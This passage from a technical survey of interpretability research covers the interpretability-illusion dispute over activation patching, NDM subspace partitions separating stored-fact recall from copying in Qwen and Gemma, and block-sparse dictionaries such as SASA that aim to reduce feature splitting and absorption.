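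Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments are stronger. The swap inside the MLP removed 46.7% of the logit difference but changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. Even a tiny change in probability can remove a large percentage of the logit difference. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, about half of the logit difference is gone, but the answer is the same. Wu and colleagues read the 4.2% as a failure to find anything in the MLP. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components usually contribute to the same signal, so a swap in one component that removes half of the difference is important even if it rarely changes the answer alone.

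Makelov and colleagues also reported the illusion for factual recall, where swaps made a model give the wrong city for a landmark. Wu and colleagues point out that each direction in that experiment was trained and tested on the same single pair of facts. Training may therefore have found a direction that only makes the model return the other prompt's answer. This criticism doesn't apply to the experiment with names, where Makelov and colleagues tested the direction on new names and sentence patterns.

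Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment with names and got nearly the same results. In the residual stream after layer 8, a trained direction changed the answer in 70% of cases, compared with 4% inside the MLP. The figure for the stream just before layer 8 was only about 11%, which supports Huang and Hahn's decision to run test 3 after this layer.

The two groups mostly agree about what happens in GPT-2 but disagree about how to describe it. "Illusion" seems a fair word for a direction that works just as well when the layer's weights are random. But the disagreement matters less for NDM, because all five of its tests swap parts of the residual stream.

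### Could the same thing happen with NDM?

Huang and Hahn give three reasons why they don't expect dormant pathways to explain their results. One is that NDM looks for independent subspaces, whereas DAS looks for directions with a large effect. In the two-dimensional example, the coordinates along the two diagonals always determine each other, so partitioning the space along them gives subspaces with high mutual information.

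The diagonals also score worse under NDM's objective. Suppose many activations lie along the first axis, each at distance δ from its nearest neighbour. If the space is partitioned along the original axes, the nearest-neighbour distance is δ on the first axis and 0 on the second. If it is partitioned along the diagonals, the distance is 0.71δ on each, or 1.41δ in total. NDM would therefore choose the original axes, and swapping either of them has no effect.

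This answers the example convincingly, but real subspaces are not fully independent. The merging rule allows two subspaces to share some information, measured over a wide range of texts. Two subspaces could be nearly independent across MiniPile and still vary together in a narrow set of sentences about Mary and John. Swapping one without the other could then create a combination that never occurs in this task.

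The problem is also less likely because they swap parts of the residual stream, as Makelov and colleagues recommend, though this doesn't rule it out.

They also looked at what the subspaces encode. Their findings are good evidence in test 1, where the label predicts the effect, but provide no evidence in test 3, where the most important subspace has no label.

These reasons make a dormant pathway an unlikely explanation for test 1, but I am less confident about test 3. Researchers could check test 3 the way Makelov and colleagues checked their direction, by removing from the subspace whatever the name movers can't read and repeating the swap. They could also swap everything except the subspace. If the model reads the position only from this subspace, the answer should barely change.

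### Stored knowledge against the text in two larger models

Huang and Hahn had no comparably detailed circuit descriptions for larger models, so they looked for a situation in which two mechanisms compete. Each prompt makes a false claim about a laureate, such as that Max Planck's Nobel Prize was in Literature, and ends with an unfinished sentence about the same person, "Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in". The model can answer "Physics" from what it learned in training (parametric knowledge) or copy "Literature" from the text (context knowledge). If different subspaces serve the two mechanisms, it should be possible to disrupt one mechanism without disrupting the other.

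The names came from the prizewinners in RAVEL, a dataset of facts about people, places and other entities. Huang and Hahn kept only the laureates whose field the model knew and could give in a single token. Out of 927, this left 552 for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 719 for Gemma-2-2B. They then replaced one or both mentions of the person with a made-up name of the same number of tokens:

| Version | First mention | Second mention | What should still work |
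|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Max Planck | Max Planck | Both mechanisms |
| Param Corrupt | Made-up name | Same made-up name | Copying from the text |
| Context Corrupt | Made-up name | Max Planck | Recalling the fact |

With Param Corrupt, the model has learned nothing about the person, but it can still match the two mentions. With Context Corrupt, it has learned about the person in the second sentence, but the first sentence is about somebody else.

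They partitioned Qwen's residual stream in layer 11 of 28 and Gemma's in layer 9 of 26, in both cases just after the attention block. They didn't know where in the sentence the relevant information would be, so they swapped the chosen subspace at every token at once.

Without a swap, Qwen copied the answer from the text about 60% of the time. Replacing the entire activation with the one from Param Corrupt made it copy every time, and so did replacing only subspace 2, which has 256 of the 1,536 dimensions. When the contents of subspace 2 came from Context Corrupt instead, Qwen recalled the correct field as often as it did without a swap, so subspace 2 affects recall but not copying.

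By contrast, subspace 10, with 64 dimensions, affected only copying. In Gemma too, some subspaces had a strong effect with one kind of changed input and almost none with the other. With random, unrotated and PCA partitions, a subspace that affected one mechanism usually affected the other too.

This is encouraging because NDM learned the rotation without any information about the two mechanisms. But Huang and Hahn again tried several settings and kept the best, so the separation may be less clear in a typical run.

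The results also don't establish what the subspaces contain. Huang and Hahn warn that a subspace could affect recall without holding the recalled fact. It might hold the person's name, which the model needs in order to look up the fact, or a signal that the name has occurred before. They don't expect every subspace to serve only one mechanism, even in a perfect partition. The separation between the two mechanisms may also be visible only in the middle layers. In the early layers, both mechanisms depend on the current token, and by the later layers the model may already have selected one answer.

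They then searched for preimages in Qwen's subspace 2 and in subspace 6, which had the second-largest effect on recall. The database contained true statements about 250 pairs of laureates, along with 2,000 sequences from MiniPile.

When the model had processed only a first name, the neighbours in subspace 2 were other first names or parts of names. Once it had processed enough of the name to identify an economist, the neighbours were other people known for economics. This would make sense if an MLP retrieves the person's field and adds it to the stream as soon as the model can identify the name.

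Subspace 6 seemed to hold the field of the last person the model had recognized, even when the current token was about something else. At the first name "Kenneth", which isn't enough to identify anyone, it still held "Literature" from the previous laureate. At tokens such as "Nobel", "Prize" and the full stop, it also held the field of a person mentioned earlier.

Huang and Hahn suggest that the two subspaces belong to successive stages. The model first recalls a fact at the person's name and stores it in a subspace like subspace 2. Attention heads then copy it to later tokens, into a subspace like subspace 6 of a later layer. Huang and Hahn think this happens repeatedly across the middle layers, which would explain why both stages are visible in layer 11.

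This is still a hypothesis, and the preimages don't always support it clearly. For subspace 2, Huang and Hahn had to lower the similarity threshold to 0.7 to find enough texts, so it probably encodes other things too. Some preimages in subspace 6 had no obvious meaning. One could test the hypothesis directly by changing the field in subspace 2 at a person's name and checking whether the corresponding subspace in a later layer changes at the following tokens. This would require a second partition of Qwen, since Huang and Hahn trained one for only one layer.

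## Dictionaries of subspaces of which few are active

Block-sparse dictionaries use only a few of their subspaces at each token, so they are better suited than NDM's partitions to properties that most tokens lack. Researchers build them mainly to avoid feature splitting, in which an SAE spreads one feature over many directions that a person must then label.

### A sum of points from a few subspaces

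Dalili and Mahdavi assume that a model builds each activation the way such a dictionary reconstructs it, by adding points from a few feature subspaces, plus some noise. They also assume that different features have nearly perpendicular subspaces.

In "The class meets on Monday", the activation at "Monday" might be the sum of a point in a weekday plane, a point in a subspace for the previous word, and points in a few other subspaces. Monday and Friday would be at different angles in the same plane. A single SAE unit can't represent both angles, because its direction is fixed and only its strength can change.

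Dalili and Mahdavi tested whether GPT-2's activations fit this description. They sorted activations from layer 7 into 256 clusters, took the 16 main directions of each cluster as a subspace, and rebuilt new activations from up to 16 of these subspaces. This captured 84.0% of the variance, compared with 74.5% for the 256 main directions of the whole data set. Both methods use at most 256 dimensions per token, so the gain comes from choosing different dimensions for different tokens. This doesn't imply that any of the subspaces corresponds to a feature.

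### Covering a circle with single directions

Suppose a feature's values lie on a circle of radius 1, and a dictionary can use only one direction at a time, with a non-negative coefficient. If a point is at an angle θ from a direction, the smallest possible error when reconstructing it with that direction is sin θ. For an error of at most 0.1, θ can be at most 5.74 degrees, so each direction covers 11.48 degrees and the full circle takes 32 directions. For an error of at most 0.01, it takes 315. One two-dimensional block reconstructs every point exactly.

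Dalili and Mahdavi prove how this number grows for features with more dimensions. Let the feature have d dimensions and values of length t, and let the dictionary use at most k directions for it at a time, where k is less than d. To rebuild every value to within ε, the number of directions N must satisfy

N ≥ C (t/ε)^((d − k)/k)

C doesn't depend on ε. For the circle, d is 2 and k is 1, so the exponent is 1 and a tenfold smaller error takes about ten times as many directions. For a six-dimensional feature and one direction at a time, the exponent is 5, and the same improvement takes about 100,000 times as many. (The theorem allows negative coefficients, which would halve the number for the circle to 16, but this doesn't change the exponent.)

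The proof compares areas on the sphere of radius t. Any k directions span a subspace, and the values within ε of it form a thin band whose share of the sphere's area is at most proportional to (ε/t)^(d − k). N directions give at most kN^k such bands. Together these bands must cover all the feature's values, and solving for N gives the bound.

This works only if the values fill some patch of the sphere, however small. Seven separate points don't fill one. If the weekdays are seven points, as Gupta and colleagues' results suggest, seven directions reconstruct them exactly and there is nothing left to split. A curve that winds through three dimensions doesn't fill a patch either, so the bound for three dimensions doesn't apply to it.

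The bound also disappears once k reaches d. Two active directions are enough to represent any point in a plane, and even with non-negative coefficients the dictionary needs only three directions, 120 degrees apart. An SAE that uses 120 directions per token can easily use two of them for the weekday. So the theorem shows that splitting is unavoidable only when a feature has more dimensions than the SAE has active directions available for it.

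Dalili and Mahdavi extend the bound to activations that contain several features if μ(2s − 1) is less than 1, where s is the number of active features and μ is the largest cosine between directions in two different features' subspaces. With ten active features, μ must be below 0.053. They also trained a dictionary on GPT-2 with ten active blocks per token. Among its 500 most active blocks, the largest cosine between two blocks had a median of 0.131. If those blocks resemble the model's features, the extended bound doesn't apply to GPT-2.

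### Why training can favour more directions than necessary

Even when an SAE can afford to use two directions at once, its training objective may be lower with more of them in the dictionary. The usual objective adds half the squared error to λ times the sum of the coefficients' sizes. Take the point (0.71, 0.71) on the unit circle, with λ = 0.1:

| Directions in use | Coefficients | Half the squared error | Penalty | Total |
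|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal and vertical | 0.61 and 0.61 | 0.010 | 0.121 | 0.131 |
| Diagonal | 0.90 | 0.005 | 0.090 | 0.095 |

The coefficients in each row are the best possible for those directions. The horizontal and vertical directions already span the plane, so adding the diagonal doesn't let the dictionary represent anything new. It lowers the total because one coefficient of 0.90 carries a smaller penalty than two of 0.61. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that the same is true of any additional direction inside a feature's subspace of two or more dimensions.

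Their proof concerns a single feature without noise, whose values are spread evenly over a sphere. It assumes that λ is smaller than t/√d and that each input gets the best possible coefficients, whereas a real SAE has to compute them with an encoder. It covers only the penalty on the coefficients' total size. Dalili and Mahdavi point out that it doesn't establish the same preference for TopK SAEs, which instead keep a fixed number of the largest coefficients. The proof shows that adding a direction helps, but not how many directions training will end up with.

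In experiments with artificial data, TopK SAEs hardly split features until they were allowed too few coefficients per activation. Each activation was the sum of four features with between 1 and 16 dimensions. With 64 coefficients per activation, the SAE used about 32 directions for a 16-dimensional feature. With 32 coefficients, it used 647, and the share of that feature's variance it reconstructed fell from 93% to 47%. For four-dimensional features, it used about eight directions in both cases. We would expect two directions per dimension if coefficients can't be negative, since each axis then needs one direction for its positive side and one for its negative side.

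Published SAEs for language models show something similar. Dalili and Mahdavi grouped the SAEs' directions into clusters and counted the dimensions needed to explain 80% of each cluster's variance. The median cluster had 2.18 directions per dimension in GPT-2 and 1.67 in Mistral 7B. These ratios indicate some redundancy, but far less than the very rapid growth in the theorem.

Months in Mistral are a clearer case of splitting. In the SAE that Engels and colleagues trained, 77 directions responded selectively to month names, and the 12 most important contributed 28% of their total activity. In Dalili and Mahdavi's block dictionary, eight blocks responded selectively, and two of them contributed 67% of theirs.

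Splitting also matters for how SAEs scale. Dalili and Mahdavi cite *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) for the finding that an SAE may use many directions for one curved feature and so learn far fewer distinct features than it has directions. Counting directions would then overestimate how much of the model the dictionary covers.

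Bhalla and colleagues found that trained SAEs recover curved features in fragments, and they call this "dilution". They also give conditions under which an idealized sparse decoder could capture a curve compactly. The architecture therefore doesn't force an SAE to split such a feature, but training often does.

### How SASA selects and shrinks its blocks

Dalili and Mahdavi call their method Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders (SASA). For each block k, an encoder matrix E_k maps the activation h to a short vector of coordinates, six in the main GPT-2 experiment. The network keeps only the s blocks whose coordinate vectors have the largest norms. For each kept block, a decoder matrix D_k maps the coordinates back to a full-length vector, and the sum of these vectors is the rebuilt activation.

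The network selects blocks by length alone, so it treats a block with six moderate coordinates the same as a block of equal length with one large coordinate. This removes the incentive in the diagonal example.

Training minimizes

average of ‖h − rebuilt h‖² + λ Σ_k ‖D_k E_k‖_*

The second term is the penalty that lets a block drop unneeded dimensions. The product D_k E_k maps an activation to what block k would contribute to its reconstruction, and the penalty is the nuclear norm of this product, which is the sum of its singular values. Another term trains long-inactive coordinates to reconstruct the remaining error.

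For one feature spread evenly over a sphere, with one active block at a time, Dalili and Mahdavi prove that the best possible solution uses a single block, which spans exactly the feature's subspace. The result requires the block to have at least d dimensions and the penalty weight λ to be positive and smaller than t²/d. Without the penalty, two identical blocks could share the inputs and do equally well. The penalty rules this out because each block would need all d dimensions, and it counts each block's dimensions separately.

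The proof identifies the best solution but doesn't show that training reaches it. It doesn't cover several features at once, where the encoder also has to determine which blocks belong to which feature.

In a test with artificial features of known dimension, the penalty removed only some of the excess dimensions. Blocks that represented one-dimensional features used 7.1 dimensions on average without the penalty and 4.2 with it. Blocks for eight-dimensional features, which had little excess to remove, went from 8.1 to 7.9.

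Dalili and Mahdavi also argue that blocks may need less training data, which would be useful because running Mistral to obtain activations takes about 25 times as long as training SASA on them. They compare a number of examples sufficient to estimate a subspace with the number an SAE needs just for every direction to appear at least once. For the circle, with an error of 0.1, 95% confidence and 768 dimensions, their formulas give about 529,000 examples for the subspace and 86 for the 16 single directions. Any two noiseless points in different directions determine the plane, so 529,000 is a very loose estimate. A smaller permitted error only widens the gap for a circle. Under these formulas, blocks can need fewer examples only if the feature has more than two dimensions and the permitted error is small enough.

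### Results on GPT-2 and Mistral

The main comparison uses the residual stream entering layer 7 of GPT-2 Small. SASA and three kinds of SAE each had 24,576 directions, trained on 300 million tokens from OpenWebText, and used about 120 coordinates per token. BatchTopK SAEs select the largest coefficients across a batch rather than at each token. Matryoshka SAEs nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones, and each dictionary has to reconstruct the activation on its own.

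The comparison focuses on absorption, a failure that often accompanies splitting. Suppose an SAE has a direction for words that begin with S, but this direction does not activate on "snake" because a separate direction for snakes already covers it. The label "begins with S" then has unexplained exceptions. Dalili and Mahdavi measured absorption for first letters and for ten families of concepts, including weekdays, countries, colours and animals.

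| Measure | TopK | BatchTopK | Matryoshka | SASA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction quality kept | 99.6% | 99.7% | 99.6% | 98.7% |
| Mean absorption, first letters | 21.7% | 25.3% | 37.5% | 11.3% |
| Mean absorption, concept families | 52.7% | 55.2% | 46.4% | 23.9% |
| Score of automatic labels | 86.3% | 87.7% | 88.4% | 83.2% |

The first row shows how well GPT-2 still predicts the next token from rebuilt activations, on a scale where 100% means the original activations and 0% means all zeros. SASA fell three to four times as far below 100% as the SAEs did, though the drop is still small.

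For concept families, SASA had the lowest mean absorption in all nine combinations of three dictionary sizes and three sparsity levels. For first letters, it was lowest in only four of the nine, and TopK or BatchTopK was lowest in the other five. This difference makes sense because a first letter may need only one direction, whereas a family has many members. The scoring also helped SASA on families, because it treated each six-dimensional block as one unit but scored each SAE direction separately. On first letters, it scored individual coordinates for both SASA and the SAEs.

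The training wasn't perfectly matched either. SASA used normalized activations and a gradual increase in the learning rate at the start, and the SAEs used neither.

Another test was whether the units that detect a family can also be used to identify which member is present. A simple classifier identified the member 86.2% of the time from the six coordinates of one block. The best result from up to six SAE directions was 68.9%. With up to 24 coordinates, accuracy was 94.8% for blocks and 86.7% for SAE directions.

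However, Dalili and Mahdavi selected only units that were active on at least half of a family's examples. Suppose an SAE had one direction for each weekday, and the days were about equally common. Each direction would be active on about a seventh of the examples, so this rule would exclude all seven, although together they would identify the day perfectly. The test shows that a block keeps the members of a family together, but it can't show that the SAE lacks the same information.

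For Mistral 7B, the comparison is much less even:

| | Published SAE | SASA |
|---|---|---|
| Directions in the dictionary | 65,536 | 32,768 |
| Training tokens | 1 billion | 500 million |
| Active coordinates per token | 285 | 80 |
| Prediction quality kept | 94.1% | 95.1% |
| Mean absorption, first letters | 66.1% | 25.9% |

SASA did better than the SAE with half the directions and half the tokens. But the SAE is an older design that penalizes the coefficients' total size, and it has more than three times as many active coordinates. On GPT-2, absorption in BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs rose steeply with the number of active coordinates. Part of the difference on Mistral may therefore not be due to blocks.

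Dalili and Mahdavi also intervened on Mistral with prompts such as "The class meets on Monday. The class meets on". The model normally gives weekday names a combined probability of 90.0%. Removing the weekday block's part of the activation at "Monday" reduced this to 45.2%, while removing a random subspace of the same size had no effect. In the opposite test, they replaced the weekday with an unrelated noun such as "lamp" and added the block's average weekday vector at twice its normal strength. The probability of a weekday name rose from 5.0% to 80.1%. The results for months were similar.

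These are good tests of whether the block makes the model expect a weekday, but they add up the probabilities of all seven names, so they don't test the block's internal geometry. To test the geometry, one would have to move the activation inside the block from Monday's position to Friday's and check that the answer changes to match.

### Block-sparse featurizers in vision models

Fel and colleagues developed much the same idea for images under the name block-sparse featurizers. All their experiments use vision models, image generators or artificial data, so the results support the general idea but aren't evidence about language models.

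They tried three versions. The simplest, called Vanilla, resembles SASA without the rank penalty: it learns an encoder and a decoder separately and keeps the k longest blocks. Group Lasso shortens every block by a fixed amount and drops those that reach zero. The Grassmannian version, which they use most, requires the directions within each block to be perpendicular and doesn't learn a separate encoder. If the rows of D_g are the directions of block g, and the activation x is written as a row, the block's coordinates are

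z_g = γ x D_gᵀ

where γ is one learned number for the entire dictionary. Apart from this factor, a block's coordinates are simply the activation's projection onto its subspace. The name comes from the Grassmannian, the mathematical term for the set of all subspaces of a given dimension.

This makes blocks easy to interpret but makes interference between them harder to avoid. Suppose two one-dimensional blocks are 60 degrees apart, and a feature of strength 2 lies along the first. Its projection onto the second is 1, even if the second block's own feature is absent. If k is 2, the second block would be selected over a third, perpendicular block with a feature of strength 0.9. A separate encoder could avoid this by measuring the second block along a direction perpendicular to the first.

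On artificial sums of circles, spheres and other shapes, a single block recovered between 93% and 97% of a feature's variance, depending on the version. A TopK SAE recovered about 53%. The mixture of factor analyzers recovered only 38%, because it describes each activation by one region of the space, while these activations contain several features at once. Fel and colleagues generated the data from the same model that motivated their design, so their method was likely to do well on it.

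Dictionaries for the vision model DINOv3 were compared by how many bits it takes to describe an activation. An important part of the description is which units are active, and blocks need fewer bits for this. With the dictionary sizes from the GPT-2 experiment, it takes about 179 bits to name 20 of 4,096 blocks and about 1,089 to name 120 of 24,576 directions. Larger blocks leave less error but need more coordinates. On DINOv3, blocks of two to four dimensions gave the shortest descriptions, and blocks allowed up to 16 dimensions used only about three on average.

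The older vision model InceptionV1 has neurons that respond to curves at particular angles. Fel and colleagues found one block that covers all the angles. Its values trace a loop that needs more than two dimensions. A component that goes around once holds 59% of the variance, one that goes around twice holds 18%, and one that goes around three times holds 12%. A two-dimensional block would capture the main circle but not the way it bends. Karkada and colleagues found the same kind of structure for months in language models.

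Fel and colleagues suspect that blocks would suit language poorly if applied to it directly, because its features may be hierarchical or change over time. SASA's results on weekdays and months suggest that blocks suit at least some features of language. But weekdays and months are among the features we would most expect blocks to suit, so the results don't show how well blocks suit language in general.

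*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) is a more recent test on models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. Redirecting a robot's reach through its image representation took about 20 three-dimensional blocks or 36 SAE directions. But the blocks contained more coordinates in total and reproduced only 85% of the effect of a full patch, compared with 97% for the SAE directions.

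### Features that still split, and blocks that merge them

Jerpelea and Ananthram tested the Grassmannian version on harder artificial data and found that splitting still occurs, although less often than in SAEs. The data had 128 features in a 128-dimensional space, half of them straight lines and half curved shapes such as circles and helices. Each activation was the sum of four features. The dictionary had 256 three-dimensional blocks with four active at a time, which should suit this data almost perfectly.

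| Method | Features occur independently | Features occur together |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, best single direction | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| SAE, directions grouped after training | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Block-sparse featurizer | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Each number is the average share of a feature's variance that one unit recovers, and the second row shows the better of two grouping methods. Blocks do clearly better, but 0.77 is well below the range that Fel and colleagues reported. The difference may come from crowding, since the 128 features can need up to 256 dimensions in total, twice as many as the space has.

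Jerpelea and Ananthram then trained ten dictionaries that differed only in their random starting values. Every feature fitted into a single block in at least one dictionary, but the same feature often needed two blocks in others. Changing the total number of blocks didn't help, even when there were exactly as many blocks as features. Allowing more active blocks made the splitting worse, and with eight active blocks every feature was split.

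The two halves of a split feature were usually almost perpendicular, unlike in an SAE, where splitting gives neighbouring directions that cover neighbouring pieces of a curve. Jerpelea and Ananthram tracked 83 such pairs during training. Both blocks began to follow the same feature early, became more similar for a while, then moved apart until each captured what the other missed. They say they don't fully understand why. The features in this data fit into three dimensions, so having enough room in each block doesn't guarantee that training will use it well.

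Their remedy, Tournament Top-K, changes how the dictionary chooses its active blocks. It goes through the blocks from longest to shortest and skips any block whose subspace overlaps noticeably with one it has already accepted, and the accepted block gets a win. If two blocks later overlap strongly, the one with more wins permanently excludes the other. Since the two can no longer be active together, each has to learn the whole feature, and eventually only one is needed. On the data where features occur together, the share of curved features recovered well rose from 0.77 to 0.90.

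The opposite problem is merging. A single three-dimensional block sometimes contained up to three unrelated straight-line features. Engels and colleagues call such a block reducible, because separate directions would describe its contents just as well. A researcher who sees only that the block is active can't tell which of its features are present.

Jerpelea and Ananthram also trained dictionaries on DINOv3 and another vision model, CLIP, and report briefly that most features were split across several blocks. They had to remove quite a few blocks at once to affect the features they tested. They didn't study a language model, so we don't know how often SASA's blocks on GPT-2 split or merge in the same way.

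*Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (Chang and Krutsylo, 2026) tries to keep features together by guiding the blocks with labelled objects in images. On DINOv3, the strongest examples for its blocks scored 93% for coherence, compared with 68% for ordinary blocks trained with the same object labels. Guiding the blocks with labels gives up one of the main attractions of these dictionaries, which is that nobody has to choose the concepts in advance.

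### How to label a block

Labelling a block takes two steps, because the length of its coordinate vector shows how strongly the feature is present, while the vector's position inside the block shows which value the feature has. Sorting tokens by this length gives the general label, such as "day of the week". To label the values, Fel and colleagues use PCA to plot the block's contributions to the rebuilt activations, since the block's own axes are arbitrary. In images, they colour each patch by its position in the plot, so parts with similar values have similar colours. For text, we can read the tokens in each region of the plot, or search for one token's nearest neighbours inside the block, as Huang and Hahn do. Tokens where the block is zero drop out of this search, whereas a search in a partition also has to deal with tokens that lack the property.

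Choosing examples by length alone can produce a misleading label. Dalili and Mahdavi examined block 1473 in GPT-2, which responds to days, months, years and seasons. Its five strongest examples all come from news reports with phrases such as "on Tuesday", so a reader who saw only these would label the block "weekdays in news reports". Dalili and Mahdavi's plot of the block's coordinates for a wider range of tokens shows days, months, years and seasons in different regions, so "time expressions" is a better label.

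Another GPT-2 block had the automatic label "titles and awards related to sports and competitions". Its plot has a cluster for awards, one for championships and one for sports such as football and hockey. The label doesn't cover the third cluster, because the names of sports are neither titles nor awards. Automatic labelling uses the length of a block's vector as its activation and ignores where inputs fall within the block, which may explain why SASA's labels scored lower than those of the SAEs.

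In Mistral, the average positions of the months formed a ring in calendar order once Dalili and Mahdavi removed the differences between sentences. For block 1473 in GPT-2, they fitted a projection that moves the months towards evenly spaced points in calendar order, which produced a circle. The GPT-2 circle is weaker evidence than the Mistral ring because they used the calendar to make it.

A block's length sometimes gives a feature's value as well as showing that the feature is present. Fel and colleagues rendered twelve objects under a moving artificial sun and found a DINOv3 block whose length followed the amount of light on the object. A researcher who compared only angles within this block would miss the difference between a dim scene and a bright one.

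PCA doesn't guarantee meaningful axes, because the directions of greatest variation may combine several properties. Dalili and Mahdavi acknowledge that finding a subspace doesn't provide an interpretable coordinate system inside it, and that they often have to inspect blocks by hand.

### Fixed block sizes and dependent blocks

Researchers must choose the block size before training, and no single size suits every feature. Dalili and Mahdavi compared blocks of two and six dimensions on GPT-2, with 12,288 directions and 30 active coordinates per token. The smaller blocks had less absorption for first letters (7.7% against 14.9%) but more for concept families (19.3% against 7.9%). For a fixed number of active coordinates, smaller blocks allow more features to be active but give each one fewer dimensions.

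Jerpelea and Ananthram tried mixing blocks of one, two and three dimensions, but couldn't get it to work. The larger blocks tended to have longer coordinate vectors, so they were chosen most of the time, even for features that lie along a line. When they corrected for size, the one-dimensional blocks were chosen too often instead. They calculated that assigning each feature to a block of the right size would give a lower error than using blocks of equal size. But once a feature had settled in a block, moving it would first have increased the error, so training never moved it.

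Blocks also give weaker grounds than NDM's subspaces for treating features as separate variables, because NDM merges subspaces that share too much information and a block-sparse dictionary has no such step. Dalili and Mahdavi found that only 0.16% of pairs among the 500 most active GPT-2 blocks had a cosine above 0.5, so few of these blocks point in nearly the same direction. But perpendicular blocks can still depend on each other. When features were split in Jerpelea and Ananthram's experiment, each pair of blocks was almost perpendicular but described the same feature.

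This affects interventions as well as labels. Swapping one block's contents may leave half of a feature unchanged, so a small effect doesn't show that the feature has little effect on the model's output. Because blocks overlap, removing an activation's projection onto one block can also remove part of what another block contributes. Researchers could look for split features by estimating the mutual information between the coordinates of blocks that are often active together, as NDM does for its subspaces. They could then swap dependent blocks as a group. To check whether overlap changes the result, they could compare removing the projection with subtracting only the vector that the dictionary assigns to the block.
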